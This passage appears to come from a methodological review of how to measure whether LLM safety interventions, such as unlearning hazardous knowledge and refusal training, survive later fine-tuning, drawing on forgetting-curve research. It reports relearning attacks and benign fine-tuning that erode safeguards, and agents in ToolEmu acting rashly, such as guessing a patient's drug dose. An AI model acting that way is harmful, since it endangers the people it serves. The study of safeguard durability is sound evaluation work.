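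Matching has its own weakness, because researchers choose which checkpoints to match by a score that is partly luck. Suppose an intervention yields 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 30% on hazardous questions, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 21% on average. When the researcher tests that checkpoint again on new questions, its expected score is 30%, so it appears to have regained about 9 points without any further training.

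An unlearned model that looks ignorant on one noisy test may do better on the next because of regression to the mean. *Regressive research*, a paper on experiments about unconscious thought, illustrates the effect with a test of awareness that is no better than a coin toss. The participants whom the test labels "unaware" are effectively a random sample, so they perform normally on the next task, and the experimenters who selected them mistake this for unconscious ability.

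How far a chosen score will drift back depends on how much of the variation between checkpoints is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for this:

expected true advantage = measured advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

The advantage is the distance from the average candidate, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and e is the standard deviation of the noise that the candidates do not share. If the true scores in the example had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of being identical, the multiplier would be about 0.16, and a checkpoint that measured 8 points better than average would really be 1.3 points better.

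Hu and Tang measured the problem by letting language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small test. With a test of 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar drop for a model trained to answer questions by searching. A checkpoint chosen on about 36 questions per subject scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two of the test sets, but 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions each.

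Matching can turn this drift into a false difference between methods. If one method usually produces models with 30% accuracy and another produces models with 24%, a researcher looking for a pair at 24% will pick a typical checkpoint from the second method and one from the first that scored unusually low by chance. On the next test, the first checkpoint's score will tend to rise while the second's stays the same, so the first method will seem to fade faster. Health researchers face the same problem when they compare groups of patients or hospitals before and after a policy. According to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies*, matching the groups on their earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

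The contrast between RMU and forget-retain pruning is much too large for regression to the mean to explain. Any bias from selection probably worked against the pruning method. Chen and colleagues picked its settings because they brought the starting score down to the reference model's level, so that score is more likely to be a little too low than too high, which would make the amount regained look larger. Regression to the mean would be a more plausible explanation for a difference of a few points between two carefully matched checkpoints.

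Some declines from a chosen checkpoint are real. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robotics paper, tested about 20 checkpoints per training run on 100 attempts each, and warns that the best checkpoint's score is biased upwards. But on one task, closing a dishwasher, one method's runs peaked at 97.0% success on average and ended at 27.2%, a far larger fall than chance could produce in 100 attempts.

To keep the choice of checkpoints from inflating the starting score, researchers can divide the test items in advance, use one part to choose the checkpoints, and use the other for the starting score and every later score. Because the same items are used throughout, their difficulty affects all the scores alike. The second part has to be reasonably large. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the bias on average but left individual estimates of improvement off by about 6 points. *What Broke & Why*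 puts the margin of error for a score near 50% at about 10 points with 100 questions and 4 points with 500. Researchers who don't need to match checkpoints can avoid the bias by deciding in advance which checkpoint to use, such as the last one.

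## Three measures of persistence and why they disagree

Once researchers have a sound starting score, they still need a way to express how much of the effect later training removed. Most use the amount lost, the retained share, or the amount of further training it takes to reach a set threshold. With T(t) and U(t) again standing for the scores of the treated and untreated models after t steps, on a test where lower is safer, the definitions are

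amount lost = T(t) − T(0)

retained share = (U(t) − T(t)) / (U(0) − T(0))

training to threshold = the smallest t at which T(t) ≥ c

where c is a score that the researcher chooses in advance.

The amount lost shows how much worse the treated model became. The retained share shows how much of the intervention's benefit is left, and is the only one of the three measures that depends on the untreated model. The training to threshold shows how much fine-tuning the model can undergo before it stops being acceptable, which a company needs to know before deciding how much to allow its customers.

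The two hypothetical interventions from earlier show how these measures can conflict. The untreated model complied with 80% of harmful requests. Intervention A lowered this by 30 points permanently, and B lowered it by 70 points with a half-life of 409 steps. At step 500, A has lost 0 points and retains 100% of its effect, while B has lost 40 points and retains 43%. If the threshold is 60% compliance, A never reaches it and B does after 739 steps, so A still looks more durable. But if the threshold is 45%, B looks more durable, because A is above it before any further training and B takes 409 steps to reach it.

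### Amount lost

Unlearning papers often report the amount lost, as Ataee and Triantafillou did when they reported points regained. This measure requires only two scores from one model, but their results showed that it makes weak interventions look durable.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models to answer harmful requests safely in several styles, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Llama-3-8B trained to break off an unsafe answer and give a stock refusal gave harmful responses to 77.4% of requests before the fine-tuning and 82.0% after it, a rise of 4.6 points. When it was trained instead to explain why each request was harmful, the rate rose by 25.5 points, from 35.1% to 60.6%, but the model was much safer at both times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the break-off style is less safe in absolute terms, but they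 count its smaller rise as better retention. The rise may be smaller only because that model had little safety to lose.

The same problem affects one of their broader findings. They report that harmfulness rose less in models whose replies were more like ordinary text, as measured by the original model (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67). Models whose safety training had failed could account for some of that correlation, because they would also write ordinary, compliant text and would have little safety to lose.

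A floor on the score causes a different error. On a four-choice test, a model that has only just forgotten the answers scores about 25%, and so does one whose weights have moved well beyond that point. Further training can reverse much of the change in the second model before its score rises. The model can therefore have changed internally even when the amount lost is zero and the retained share is 100%.

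Papers also differ in which starting score they subtract, and they don't always make it clear. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines its "Accuracy Gap" as the difference between accuracy after relearning and the original model's accuracy. But the 1.3-point gap it reports is the rise from 29.3% after unlearning to 30.6% after relearning. A reader who relied on the definition would conclude that nearly all the knowledge had returned, when accuracy had barely risen.

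### Retained share

Dividing by the initial effect lets us compare strong and weak interventions, but the result is unreliable when the initial effect is small. Suppose an effect of 40 points falls to 30, a retained share of 75%. An error of 2 points in the later score would move the share to 70% or 80%. If an effect of 4 points falls to 3, the share is also 75%, but the same error would move it to 25% or 125%. For Guo and colleagues' extra refusal training, which had an initial effect of only 6.2 points, the retained shares would be −166% and 255%, so those results are better reported in points.

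Calculating the retained share also requires an untreated model that has gone through the same further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two of their safety-trained models on school mathematics problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one trained on explanations. The base model, which had no safety training, refused 43.1%, but the researchers didn't fine-tune it on the mathematics problems. If its rate had stayed at 43.1% after that training, both safety-trained models would have ended up less safe than a model with no safety training, and both retained shares would be negative. Its rate would more likely have fallen too, because the judge counted any reply that failed to provide the harmful content as a refusal, and a base model gives many useless replies. Learning to solve problems step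 by step probably makes replies more direct, whether or not the model has had safety training.

### Training to threshold

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on biology text it took to bring a small model's biology loss back to a baseline level. It took 13 million after RMU and 92 million after their own method, which confines biology to a dedicated part of the network during pretraining and then deletes that part. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if the filter also removed neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. By this measure, deleting the dedicated part worked about as well as filtering biology out of the training data. The comparison is easy to understand because it is in units of training.

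The measure still combines the initial effect with its rate of decay. If an effect halves every h steps, the time it takes to shrink to the size that corresponds to the threshold is

training to threshold = h × log₂(initial effect / effect at the threshold)

Doubling the initial effect adds one half-life to this time, even though the effect decays no more slowly than before.

Some runs never reach the threshold. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), accuracy on forgotten topics that the relearning data did not cover rose from 5% after 200 steps of relearning to 15% after 1,000. With a threshold of 20%, the researchers would know only that the model lasted more than 1,000 steps. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *NeuralSurv* (2025) explains the term for survival studies, where the last follow-up may come before the event. *CleanSurvival* (2025) warns that leaving out censored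 observations or filling in values for them can shrink the sample or bias the result.

Suppose three of five runs cross a threshold at 200, 300 and 400 steps, and the other two have not crossed it when training stops at 1,000. Leaving out those two gives an average of 300 steps, which ignores the most durable models. Counting them as 1,000 gives 580, which is a lower limit on the true average. The median is 400 steps no matter when the other two would have crossed, so it is the safer figure to report. If fewer than half of the runs had crossed, the median would be unknown.

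Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid the need for a threshold by adding up the model's error on the forgotten material over a fixed number of relearning steps:

delay = sum over steps 0 to K of (error at that step − error of a fully retrained model)

The total can be computed for every run, but a high total can come from a high initial error or from slow relearning, and Tran and Woo say that it reflects both. If the effect decays exponentially and the run is long enough, the total is about 1.44 times the initial effect times the half-life. An effect of 60 points with a half-life of 100 steps therefore has the same total as one of 30 points with a half-life of 200, so the total, like a single late score, can't distinguish a strong initial effect from slow decay.

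### A disagreement between two unlearned models

Xiao and colleagues report two models whose ranking depends on the measure. Their own method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), adapts existing methods to mostly avoid the directions in which the model's activations vary most, because further training reverses changes in those directions fastest. They applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. They also used CIR, which filters each weight update to remove directions that many texts share.

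The researchers applied unlearning to Llama-3.1-8B, targeting the material behind 203 questions on computer security. They then trained the model for 100 epochs on material from 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, about 40 questions. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6%. The last three rows below are calculated from that score and the two accuracies.

| | RMU + CIR + MCU | MLP Breaking + CIR |
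|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after unlearning | 31.7% | 20.2% |
| Accuracy after relearning | 43.3% | 37.2% |
| Amount lost | 11.6 points | 17.0 points |
| Initial effect | 25.9 points | 37.4 points |
| Remaining effect | 14.3 points | 20.4 points |
| Retained share | 55% | 55% |

The RMU model lost less, the MLP Breaking model ended lower, and the two retained the same share of their initial effect. These results are consistent because both models lost about 45% of their effect, and the MLP Breaking model's initial effect was larger. A threshold would probably also favour MLP Breaking. Only the RMU model crossed 40%, and it was already above 30% before relearning began.

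The score of 20.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Xiao and colleagues define accuracy as the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option, not as the share of questions it gets right. A model that divides its probability evenly scores 25%, so a lower score means that the model favours wrong options on average. It may be steering away from the right answer, or it may have an unrelated bias, such as favouring one letter, that lowers its score on these questions.

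Some of the later rise could then be a return to guessing rather than recovered knowledge. With 25% as the floor, the MLP Breaking model lost 12.2 points instead of 17.0, close to the RMU model's 11.6, and its retained share rises to 63%. This correction is debatable, because a model that systematically selects wrong answers may still encode which answer is right.

For accuracy after relearning, Xiao and colleagues average scores over windows of ten epochs and report the highest average, not the last score of the run. This makes sense if an attacker can stop at the best moment, but it slightly exaggerates the loss because the highest of several noisy averages is partly due to luck.

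The retained shares above are also uncertain because they assume that the original model would have stayed at 57.6% after relearning, which the researchers never tested. This is plausible for computer security, where the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO lost almost all of the unlearning effect and ended between 57.0% and 57.7%. It is more doubtful for biology, where the original model scored 64.0% but the gradient ascent model reached 69.0% after relearning, which gives it a retained share of −14%. Relearning may have taught that model things the original didn't know, although with about 30 test questions, chance could also have contributed. If relearning would also have raised the original model to 69.0%, the retained share for plain RMU on biology would be 51% instead of 38%.

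Xiao and colleagues measure recovered knowledge by accuracy after relearning, not by the amount lost, because starting accuracies differ. In their matched comparison on computer security, described earlier, MLP Breaking + CIR retained 55% of its effect without MCU and 74% with it. On biology, relearning raised accuracy from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU and from 22.8% to 25.4% with it, so the method retained 84% and 94% of its effect, respectively.

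When two models start with the same score and are compared with the same untreated model, the amount lost and the retained share always rank them in the same order, because both then depend only on the later score. The amount of training needed to reach the threshold can rank them differently, since one model's score may rise early and level off while the other's rises later but ends higher.

The matched comparison supports MCU, with two reservations. First, the models with MCU needed more unlearning to reach the same starting accuracy (208 steps against 96 on computer security, and 231 against 154 on biology), and the longer unlearning might itself make the effect more durable. Second, the full results include a method, omitted from the main table, that held up better than MCU on computer security. It combines MLP Breaking + CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights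 where small changes have little effect. Its accuracy rose from 26.2% to only 28.5%, while the version with MCU rose from 25.9% to 31.6%. MCU did better on biology and on a third dataset, about the dates of historical events.

### Safety training in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gave untreated models the same further training as treated ones. It tested them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose, and another asks it to free as much disk space as possible. A safe agent looks up what it needs or asks the user before it does anything risky. Refusing is seldom the best response. An evaluator model scores each attempt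 separately for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

Plaut expected to start with safe models and see helpfulness training make them less safe. But the four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) averaged only about 1.35 for safety, even though their developers had given them safety training. They tended to act at the first opportunity. Qwen, for instance, guessed the patient's new dose and entered it in the record. Plaut therefore had to make the models safer before testing whether helpfulness training reduced their safety.

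To do so, Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks by 27 models and used direct preference optimisation to train each of the four models to prefer the safer attempts. Plaut then trained the resulting models to prefer the more helpful attempts, and gave other copies of the original models only this helpfulness training. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, with three random splits, and never scored a trained model with the evaluator whose scores had selected its training data. Plaut also tried two values of β, a setting that limits how far training moves a model from its starting point, with lower values allowing more change.

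The persistence formula is

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means the helpfulness round did not reduce safety, and 0 means it removed the entire gain. The average over the four models was 0.84 for both values of β, with 95% intervals of 0.79 to 0.90 for β = 0.05 and 0.76 to 0.94 for β = 0.1. Results for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. The table gives average scores over the four models and both evaluators, calculated from the study's detailed results.

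| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |

The choice of baseline makes the result look somewhat better. The numerator compares models after the same helpfulness training, as a retained share should. The denominator differs from the initial effect because it subtracts the untreated model's safety after helpfulness training instead of before it. Plaut chose this baseline because the original models' scores reflect their developers' decisions, and because it shows how far the second round of training moved a model relative to the furthest it could have moved. But helpfulness training alone happened to raise safety a little, which makes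 the denominator smaller and the persistence higher. Dividing by the initial effect instead gives a retained share of 73% for β = 0.05 and about 70% for β = 0.1. Most of the gain survived by either calculation, but the loss is more than a quarter of the initial effect rather than a sixth. The amount lost shows the least damage, 0.15 points for β = 0.05, or about a seventh of the initial effect, because it ignores the rise in the untreated model's safety.

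A more serious doubt is whether the helpfulness training was strong enough to test anything. Plaut considers it unlikely that the training was simply ineffective, but acknowledges not having ruled this out. The scores give some reason for concern, because helpfulness training did not make the original models more helpful on the test tasks, even though they had room to improve (some larger models scored above 2.7). For β = 0.05, safety training had lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points, and the helpfulness round restored less than a fifth of that. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since the helpfulness datasets were almost as large as the safety ones.

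Plaut points out that both rounds constrained the models equally to stay close to their starting point, so this constraint can't explain why the safety round moved them so much further. The helpful attempts may have been a weaker training signal. If so, the study shows that safety training survives weak helpfulness training, and a more effective helpfulness round might have removed more of its effect.

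Plaut notes that the formula would be unstable if the first round of training had little effect, because the denominator would be small, and says that this never happened for safety. It apparently did happen for helpfulness, which Plaut measured the same way with the order of training reversed. In a repeat of the experiment that trained a larger set of added weights, Qwen's helpfulness persistence for β = 0.1 was −1.32, with an interval from −10.40 to −0.24. That value pulled the average for the four models down to −0.16, although the other three were between 0.17 and 0.32. Safety persistence in the same repeat averaged 0.80 and 0.92 for the two values of β.

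Each model had only one follow-up test, at the end of the helpfulness round, so safety might still have been falling. If each further round removed the same share of what remained, a retained share of 73% would fall to 53% after two rounds in total and 28% after four.

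## How the measurement scale changes the verdict

The amount lost and the retained share both treat a point as meaning the same everywhere on the scale. They count a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 10% the same as one from 40% to 48%, although the first may reflect a much larger change in the model. Memory researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether people who learn something well also forget it more slowly.

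### Two tests of forgetting

In 1983 the psychologists Slamecka and McElree had people study word lists, unrelated word pairs and sentences, and gave some people more repetitions than others. They tested memory soon after study, a day later and five days later (*Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*). People who had studied more remembered more at every test, but the slopes of the forgetting curves were the same. Slamecka and McElree concluded that forgetting does not depend on how well people learned.

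In *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, Loftus (1985) argued against comparing slopes, using an analogy to radioactive decay. Suppose two lumps of the same radioactive material weigh 20 and 10 units. The larger lump loses more weight per day, so someone comparing slopes would conclude that size affects decay. But once the larger lump has shrunk to 10 units, it is identical to the smaller lump at the start and follows the same curve from then on. Loftus therefore proposed measuring how long performance takes to fall from one given level to a lower one. If that time is the same after more and less learning, the amount of learning does not affect forgetting.

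The two tests can disagree about safety interventions as well. Here are two hypothetical pairs, with the remaining effect of each intervention in points:

| Steps of further training | Halving pair: stronger | Halving pair: weaker | Parallel pair: stronger | Parallel pair: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| 300 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

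In the halving pair, the effects lose 40 and 20 points over the first 100 steps, so by the slope test the stronger one fades faster. Yet both keep half their size over those steps, and both take 100 steps to go from 40 to 20, though the stronger one starts that drop 100 steps later. In the parallel pair, both effects lose 20, 15 and then 10 points, so by the slope test they fade equally fast. But the stronger one takes about 150 steps to go from 60 to 40, while the weaker one takes 100, so the stronger one is more durable by Loftus's test.

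Published memory data looked like the parallel pair. In a 1929 experiment that Loftus reanalysed, one group studied a list for 150% of the trials needed to master it and another for 200%. Recall fell from 4.65 to 2.05 items in 3.0 days for the 150% group and 4.1 days for the 200% group. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments, and concluded that better learning slows forgetting.

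Loftus's test needs more data than the slope test. The two curves must cover some of the same levels, with enough measurements to estimate when each curve passes a given level. The test also becomes unreliable where a curve is nearly flat. If an effect is falling by 1 point per 100 steps, an error of 2 points in the score shifts the estimated crossing by 200 steps.

### Replies and four kinds of rate

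Bogartz replied in 1990 that the rate of forgetting might change with time since study and still be independent of learning. Loftus and Bamber (1990), in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, put the two definitions side by side:

Loftus: performance = m[g(learning) × e^(−time)]

Bogartz: performance = m[g(learning) × e^(−f(time))]

Here m, g and f can be any strictly increasing functions. In both formulas, m turns the information left in memory into a test score, and nobody knows its exact form. Bogartz's extra function f lets forgetting speed up or slow down over time, provided it does so equally for everyone. His definition fitted the existing data, so he sided with Slamecka and McElree. He also pointed out that Loftus had no proper statistical test, because experimenters fix the delays and measure the scores, so they have no estimate of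 the error in a crossing time. Loftus and Bamber accepted this and noted that Bogartz's method supplied the missing test, since Loftus's definition holds only if f is a straight line.

They defended the definition itself with an analogy. If a single number describes the state of a memory, learning and forgetting are like going up and down a ladder, where everyone on a given rung has the same way down, however high they climbed. If the state has several dimensions, learning and forgetting are more like going up and down a mountain, where two climbers at the same height can be on different paths. When forgetting curves fail Loftus's test, every model that describes the state of a memory with a single number is wrong.

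Language models with the same score appear to be capable of being in different states. In the imitation experiment described earlier, two models behaved alike but relearned an unwanted capability at very different speeds. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, likewise report that models matched on their safety score regained safety faster if they had previously received more safety training. Loftus had warned that equal scores probably do not imply equal states when people learn by different methods, such as mental images and rote repetition. The same concern applies to comparing different kinds of intervention. If an RMU model and a pruned model pass through the same score and then diverge, the difference may have little to do with how strong either intervention was at the start.

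Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, argued that the two sides were partly talking past each other, because they used "rate of forgetting" for different things. In one of his examples, people with more learning start at 10 items and level off at 4, while people with less learning start at 5 and level off at 1. The part that can be forgotten decays exponentially at the same rate in both groups. These values follow from his formulas:

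| Measure | More learning | Less learning | Who forgets faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items lost in the first 2 units of time | 3.8 | 2.5 | More learning |
| Share of forgettable items lost in that time | 63% | 63% | Neither |
| Time to fall from 5 items to 4.25 | 2.8 | 0.4 | Less learning |
| Time to lose half of the forgettable items | 1.4 | 1.4 | Neither |

The rows don't contradict each other. The amount lost corresponds to the first row, the retained share to the second, and a half-life to the fourth. Training to threshold is related to the third, except that counting begins at the start of further training instead of at a common level.

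Wixted thought the more important disagreement was over how much the scale matters, which depends on the researcher's aim. Researchers can use the scores as they are to describe test performance, but to describe the hidden process they have to say how the scores relate to it. Bogartz had tried to describe the hidden process, but Wixted showed that three other models fitted the same data equally well. In at least one of them, more learning slows forgetting as Loftus measures it.

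### The dispute since then

*Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* (Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala, 2024) tested this again with five-second piano clips. In each of two experiments, 60 students heard 30 clips once or twice, then tried to tell old clips from new ones immediately, an hour later and a day later. Those who had heard the clips twice recognised more of them, and recognition declined over time, but there was no evidence that the two groups forgot at different rates. The researchers had found the same with verbal material, and take the combined results as evidence that forgetting is independent of learning.

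They deliberately measure forgetting in items, not percentages. If one group falls from 8 items to 6 and another from 4 to 2, they say that both forget at the same rate, although the losses are 25% and 50%. Loftus's test could not compare their rates, because the two groups' scores do not overlap.

They did, however, check their result on more than one scale. Their main analysis used log-odds, and they also found no difference in forgetting between the groups when they analysed raw hit rates and a standard measure of discrimination. This agreement may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, because curves that are exactly parallel on one scale will usually not be parallel on another. In the first experiment, the estimated forgetting over a day was 0.98 on the log-odds scale. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to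 0.84, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one almost as large as the forgetting itself.

Whether parallel slopes are a general law remains open. Rivera-Lares and colleagues think they may be, but when Wixted fitted curves to later data from Slamecka's laboratory, the decay rate fell as learning increased. Because the data covered only three delays, he treated this only as a reason for caution. The shape of forgetting is also unsettled. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of published retention data, found that logarithmic curves were most often the best fit, that straight lines did well more often than earlier work had suggested, and that power functions did worse. Without an agreed formula for the hidden process, researchers can't derive the right scale from theory.

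### Percentage points and log-odds

Safety researchers are most likely to be choosing between percentage points and log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A model that complies with 10% of harmful requests has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no lower or upper limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

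| Harmful compliance | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.41 |
| 48% | 0.923 | −0.08 |

If the rate of harmful replies rises from 2% to 10%, or from 40% to 48%, the increase is 8 percentage points, or eight more harmful replies per hundred requests. The two increases are equally bad for someone who has to deal with the harm. But the first multiplies the odds by 5.4 and adds 1.69 to the log-odds, while the second multiplies the odds by 1.4 and adds 0.33. The first is therefore arguably five times as large for someone who wants to know how far the training moved the model.

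The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety than Llama-2 in percentage points (26.3 against 15.8), but Llama-2 lost twice as much in log-odds (4.2 against 2.1). The log-odds result is sensitive to chance, however, because Llama-2's starting rate of 0.3% amounts to about one harmful reply in 330. With three such replies, Llama-2's loss would be about 3.0, and with none it would be infinite, because 0% has no finite log-odds. Near zero, log-odds can exaggerate chance differences that look trivial in points.

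Retained shares change with the scale too. Suppose that an untreated model complies with 90% of harmful requests throughout, and that the interventions in the halving pair lower this by 80 and 40 points:

| Steps | Compliance, stronger | Compliance, weaker | Effect in log-odds, stronger | Effect in log-odds, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 4.39 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 50% | 70% | 2.20 | 1.35 |
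| 200 | 70% | 80% | 1.35 | 0.81 |

Measured in points, each effect keeps 50% after 100 steps, but in log-odds the stronger keeps 50% and the weaker 61%, so the weaker looks more durable. Loftus's test gives the same result on both scales, since the weaker intervention's column is still the stronger one's moved up by a row. Rescaling changes the heights of the curves but not the times.

### Why the same push moves some scores less

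Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect small movements near the ends of the scale. They study how a small update to a model changes its alignment score, the probability that its reply meets some standard such as safety. For one prompt, their result has this form:

change in score ≈ p × (1 − p) × push

where p is the current probability of an aligned reply. The push measures how far the update raises the words that are typical of aligned replies relative to those typical of non-aligned ones. A push of 0.1 changes the score by 2.5 points when p is 50%, by 0.9 points when it is 10% or 90%, and by 0.2 points when it is 2% or 98%.

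The factor arises because a model turns its internal scores for possible next words into probabilities that must add up to one. If nearly all the probability is already on words that lead to a refusal, a push toward refusal can add little, and a small push toward compliance only multiplies a tiny probability by a modest amount. A model with 1% harmful compliance can therefore receive several pushes toward compliance before a test shows much change, so it may look more durable than a model at 30% under exactly the same training.

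In the simplest case, when the first word decides the whole reply, using log-odds removes the factor p × (1 − p). A small change in the probability p changes the log-odds by that change divided by p × (1 − p), so the same push adds about the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. This is the best argument for comparing changes in log-odds and for fitting growth curves on that scale.

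The formula holds only for small updates, and further training can involve hundreds of them. It also doesn't imply that the push stays constant, since the push depends on the training data and the model's state. In fact, Huang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why later training tends to reverse alignment.

The full theorem also applies the factor separately to each prompt and at each point in a reply, not to the overall score. Here p is the chance that the reply will end up aligned given the words so far. Suppose two models each comply with 50% of requests, but the first has a 50% chance of complying with any given request, while the second always complies with half of them and never with the rest. Their overall log-odds are identical, but the factor is 0.25 for every request in the first model and zero for every request in the second, so a small update would change the first model's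 behavior and barely change the second's.

### Requests that cross a threshold at different times

Even on a well-chosen scale, the average over many requests can follow a different curve from the individual requests. One reason is that most tests record only a pass or a fail. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) describes this effect in human memory. Memories vary in strength, and people recall a memory only if its strength is above a threshold. If every memory weakens steadily, the share that people recall still falls slowly at first, then quickly as most memories cross the threshold, then slowly again.

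Refusals could behave in the same way. Suppose that each harmful request has a margin, the distance by which the model is on the refusing side, and that further training lowers every margin by one unit per 100 steps. The margins start with an average of 3 and a normal distribution around it. With a standard deviation of either 1 or 2, the model would comply with these shares of requests:

| Steps | Compliance, margins close together (SD 1) | Compliance, margins spread out (SD 2) |
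|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 100 | 2% | 16% |
| 200 | 16% | 31% |
| 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 84% | 69% |
| 500 | 98% | 84% |

Every margin in both columns shrank at the same constant rate, but the intervention in the middle column appears to hold for 100 steps and then collapse. A researcher would call that intervention the more durable of the two if they stopped at step 100, but the more fragile if they looked only at steps 200 to 400.

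The memory paper supports its account with an experiment in which 99 people learned word pairs. The analysis included only pairs that a person had already recalled once, so all the memories started above the threshold and were probably close in strength. As the model predicts for such memories, forgetting grew steeper with time instead of levelling off. The paper also discusses earlier work in which people practised recalling items without being told the answers. Practice strengthened the items they could recall and left the others below the threshold. Forgetting then looked slower because few items were close enough to the threshold to fall below it soon. Refusal training that greatly strengthens some refusals and misses other requests altogether could look durable for the same reason.

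Finer scores reduce this problem. Testers can sample several replies to each request and record how often the model complies. For multiple-choice questions, they can record the probability of the correct option, as Xiao and colleagues do. Testers can then see compliance with a request rise from 5% to 40%, for example, before it crosses any pass mark.

### A mixture that looks like slowing decay

Averaging can also make decay appear to slow down when the half-life within each group of requests is constant. Suppose an intervention's 80-point effect comes equally from two groups. One group's contribution halves every 50 steps and the other's every 500.

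| Steps | Fast group | Slow group | Total effect | Share of the total lost in the last 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | |
| 100 | 10.0 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 44% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 27% |
| 300 | 0.6 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 14% |

Each group loses a constant share of its effect every 100 steps, but the total seems to become more durable with age because the fast group soon has little effect left to lose. The same thing happens when researchers average training runs that decay at different rates. Murre and Chessa (2011) proved in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* that, for some distributions of rates, the average of many exponential curves is a power function, whose proportional losses shrink over time.

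Real measurements show the distortion. In *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance, the researchers first fitted curves to each person's data separately, and a power function's error was on average 31% greater than an exponential's. When they fitted one curve to all 921 measurements, the two functions did almost equally well, so the pooled data alone gave little reason to prefer the exponential.

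Loftus's test also gives a misleading result for a mixture. The total effect above falls from 80 to 40 points in about 130 steps and from 40 to 20 in another 370. An intervention with the same two half-lives that started at 40 points would reach 20 in 130 steps. By Loftus's test, the stronger intervention is nearly three times as durable between those levels, but only because most of its fast-fading part is gone by the time it reaches 40. The retained share is the better measure here, since it would be the same for both interventions at every step.

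Plotting a separate curve for each run and each group of requests would reveal a mixture of this kind, but not a mixture within a single behaviour. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, a mixture within a behaviour is likely because different directions in the weights decay at different rates. The slowing would then be a real property of the model's behaviour, but it still wouldn't mean that training had strengthened the remaining effect.

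### Conclusions that survive rescaling

Some conclusions hold under any rescaling that keeps scores in order, such as a switch from points to log-odds. On every such scale, the same model is safer at a given checkpoint, and if two models' curves cross, they cross at the same step. These rescalings therefore cannot undo the reversal in Chen and colleagues' biography experiment, where RMU fell from first to last of three methods. The step at which a model reaches a threshold also stays the same, provided the researcher converts the threshold to the new scale.

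Changing the measurement scale can change whether two slopes are equal, what share of an effect is retained, its half-life, and whether its decay is slowing. It can also change most comparisons of how much two models lost. One model's loss is larger on every scale if and only if its range of scores contains the other's. In Xiao and colleagues' matched comparison on computer security, the existing method's range (23.6% to 38.9%) contains that of their addition (23.9% to 32.6%), so the existing method lost more on any scale. Being able to draw this conclusion is a further advantage of matching models on their starting scores.

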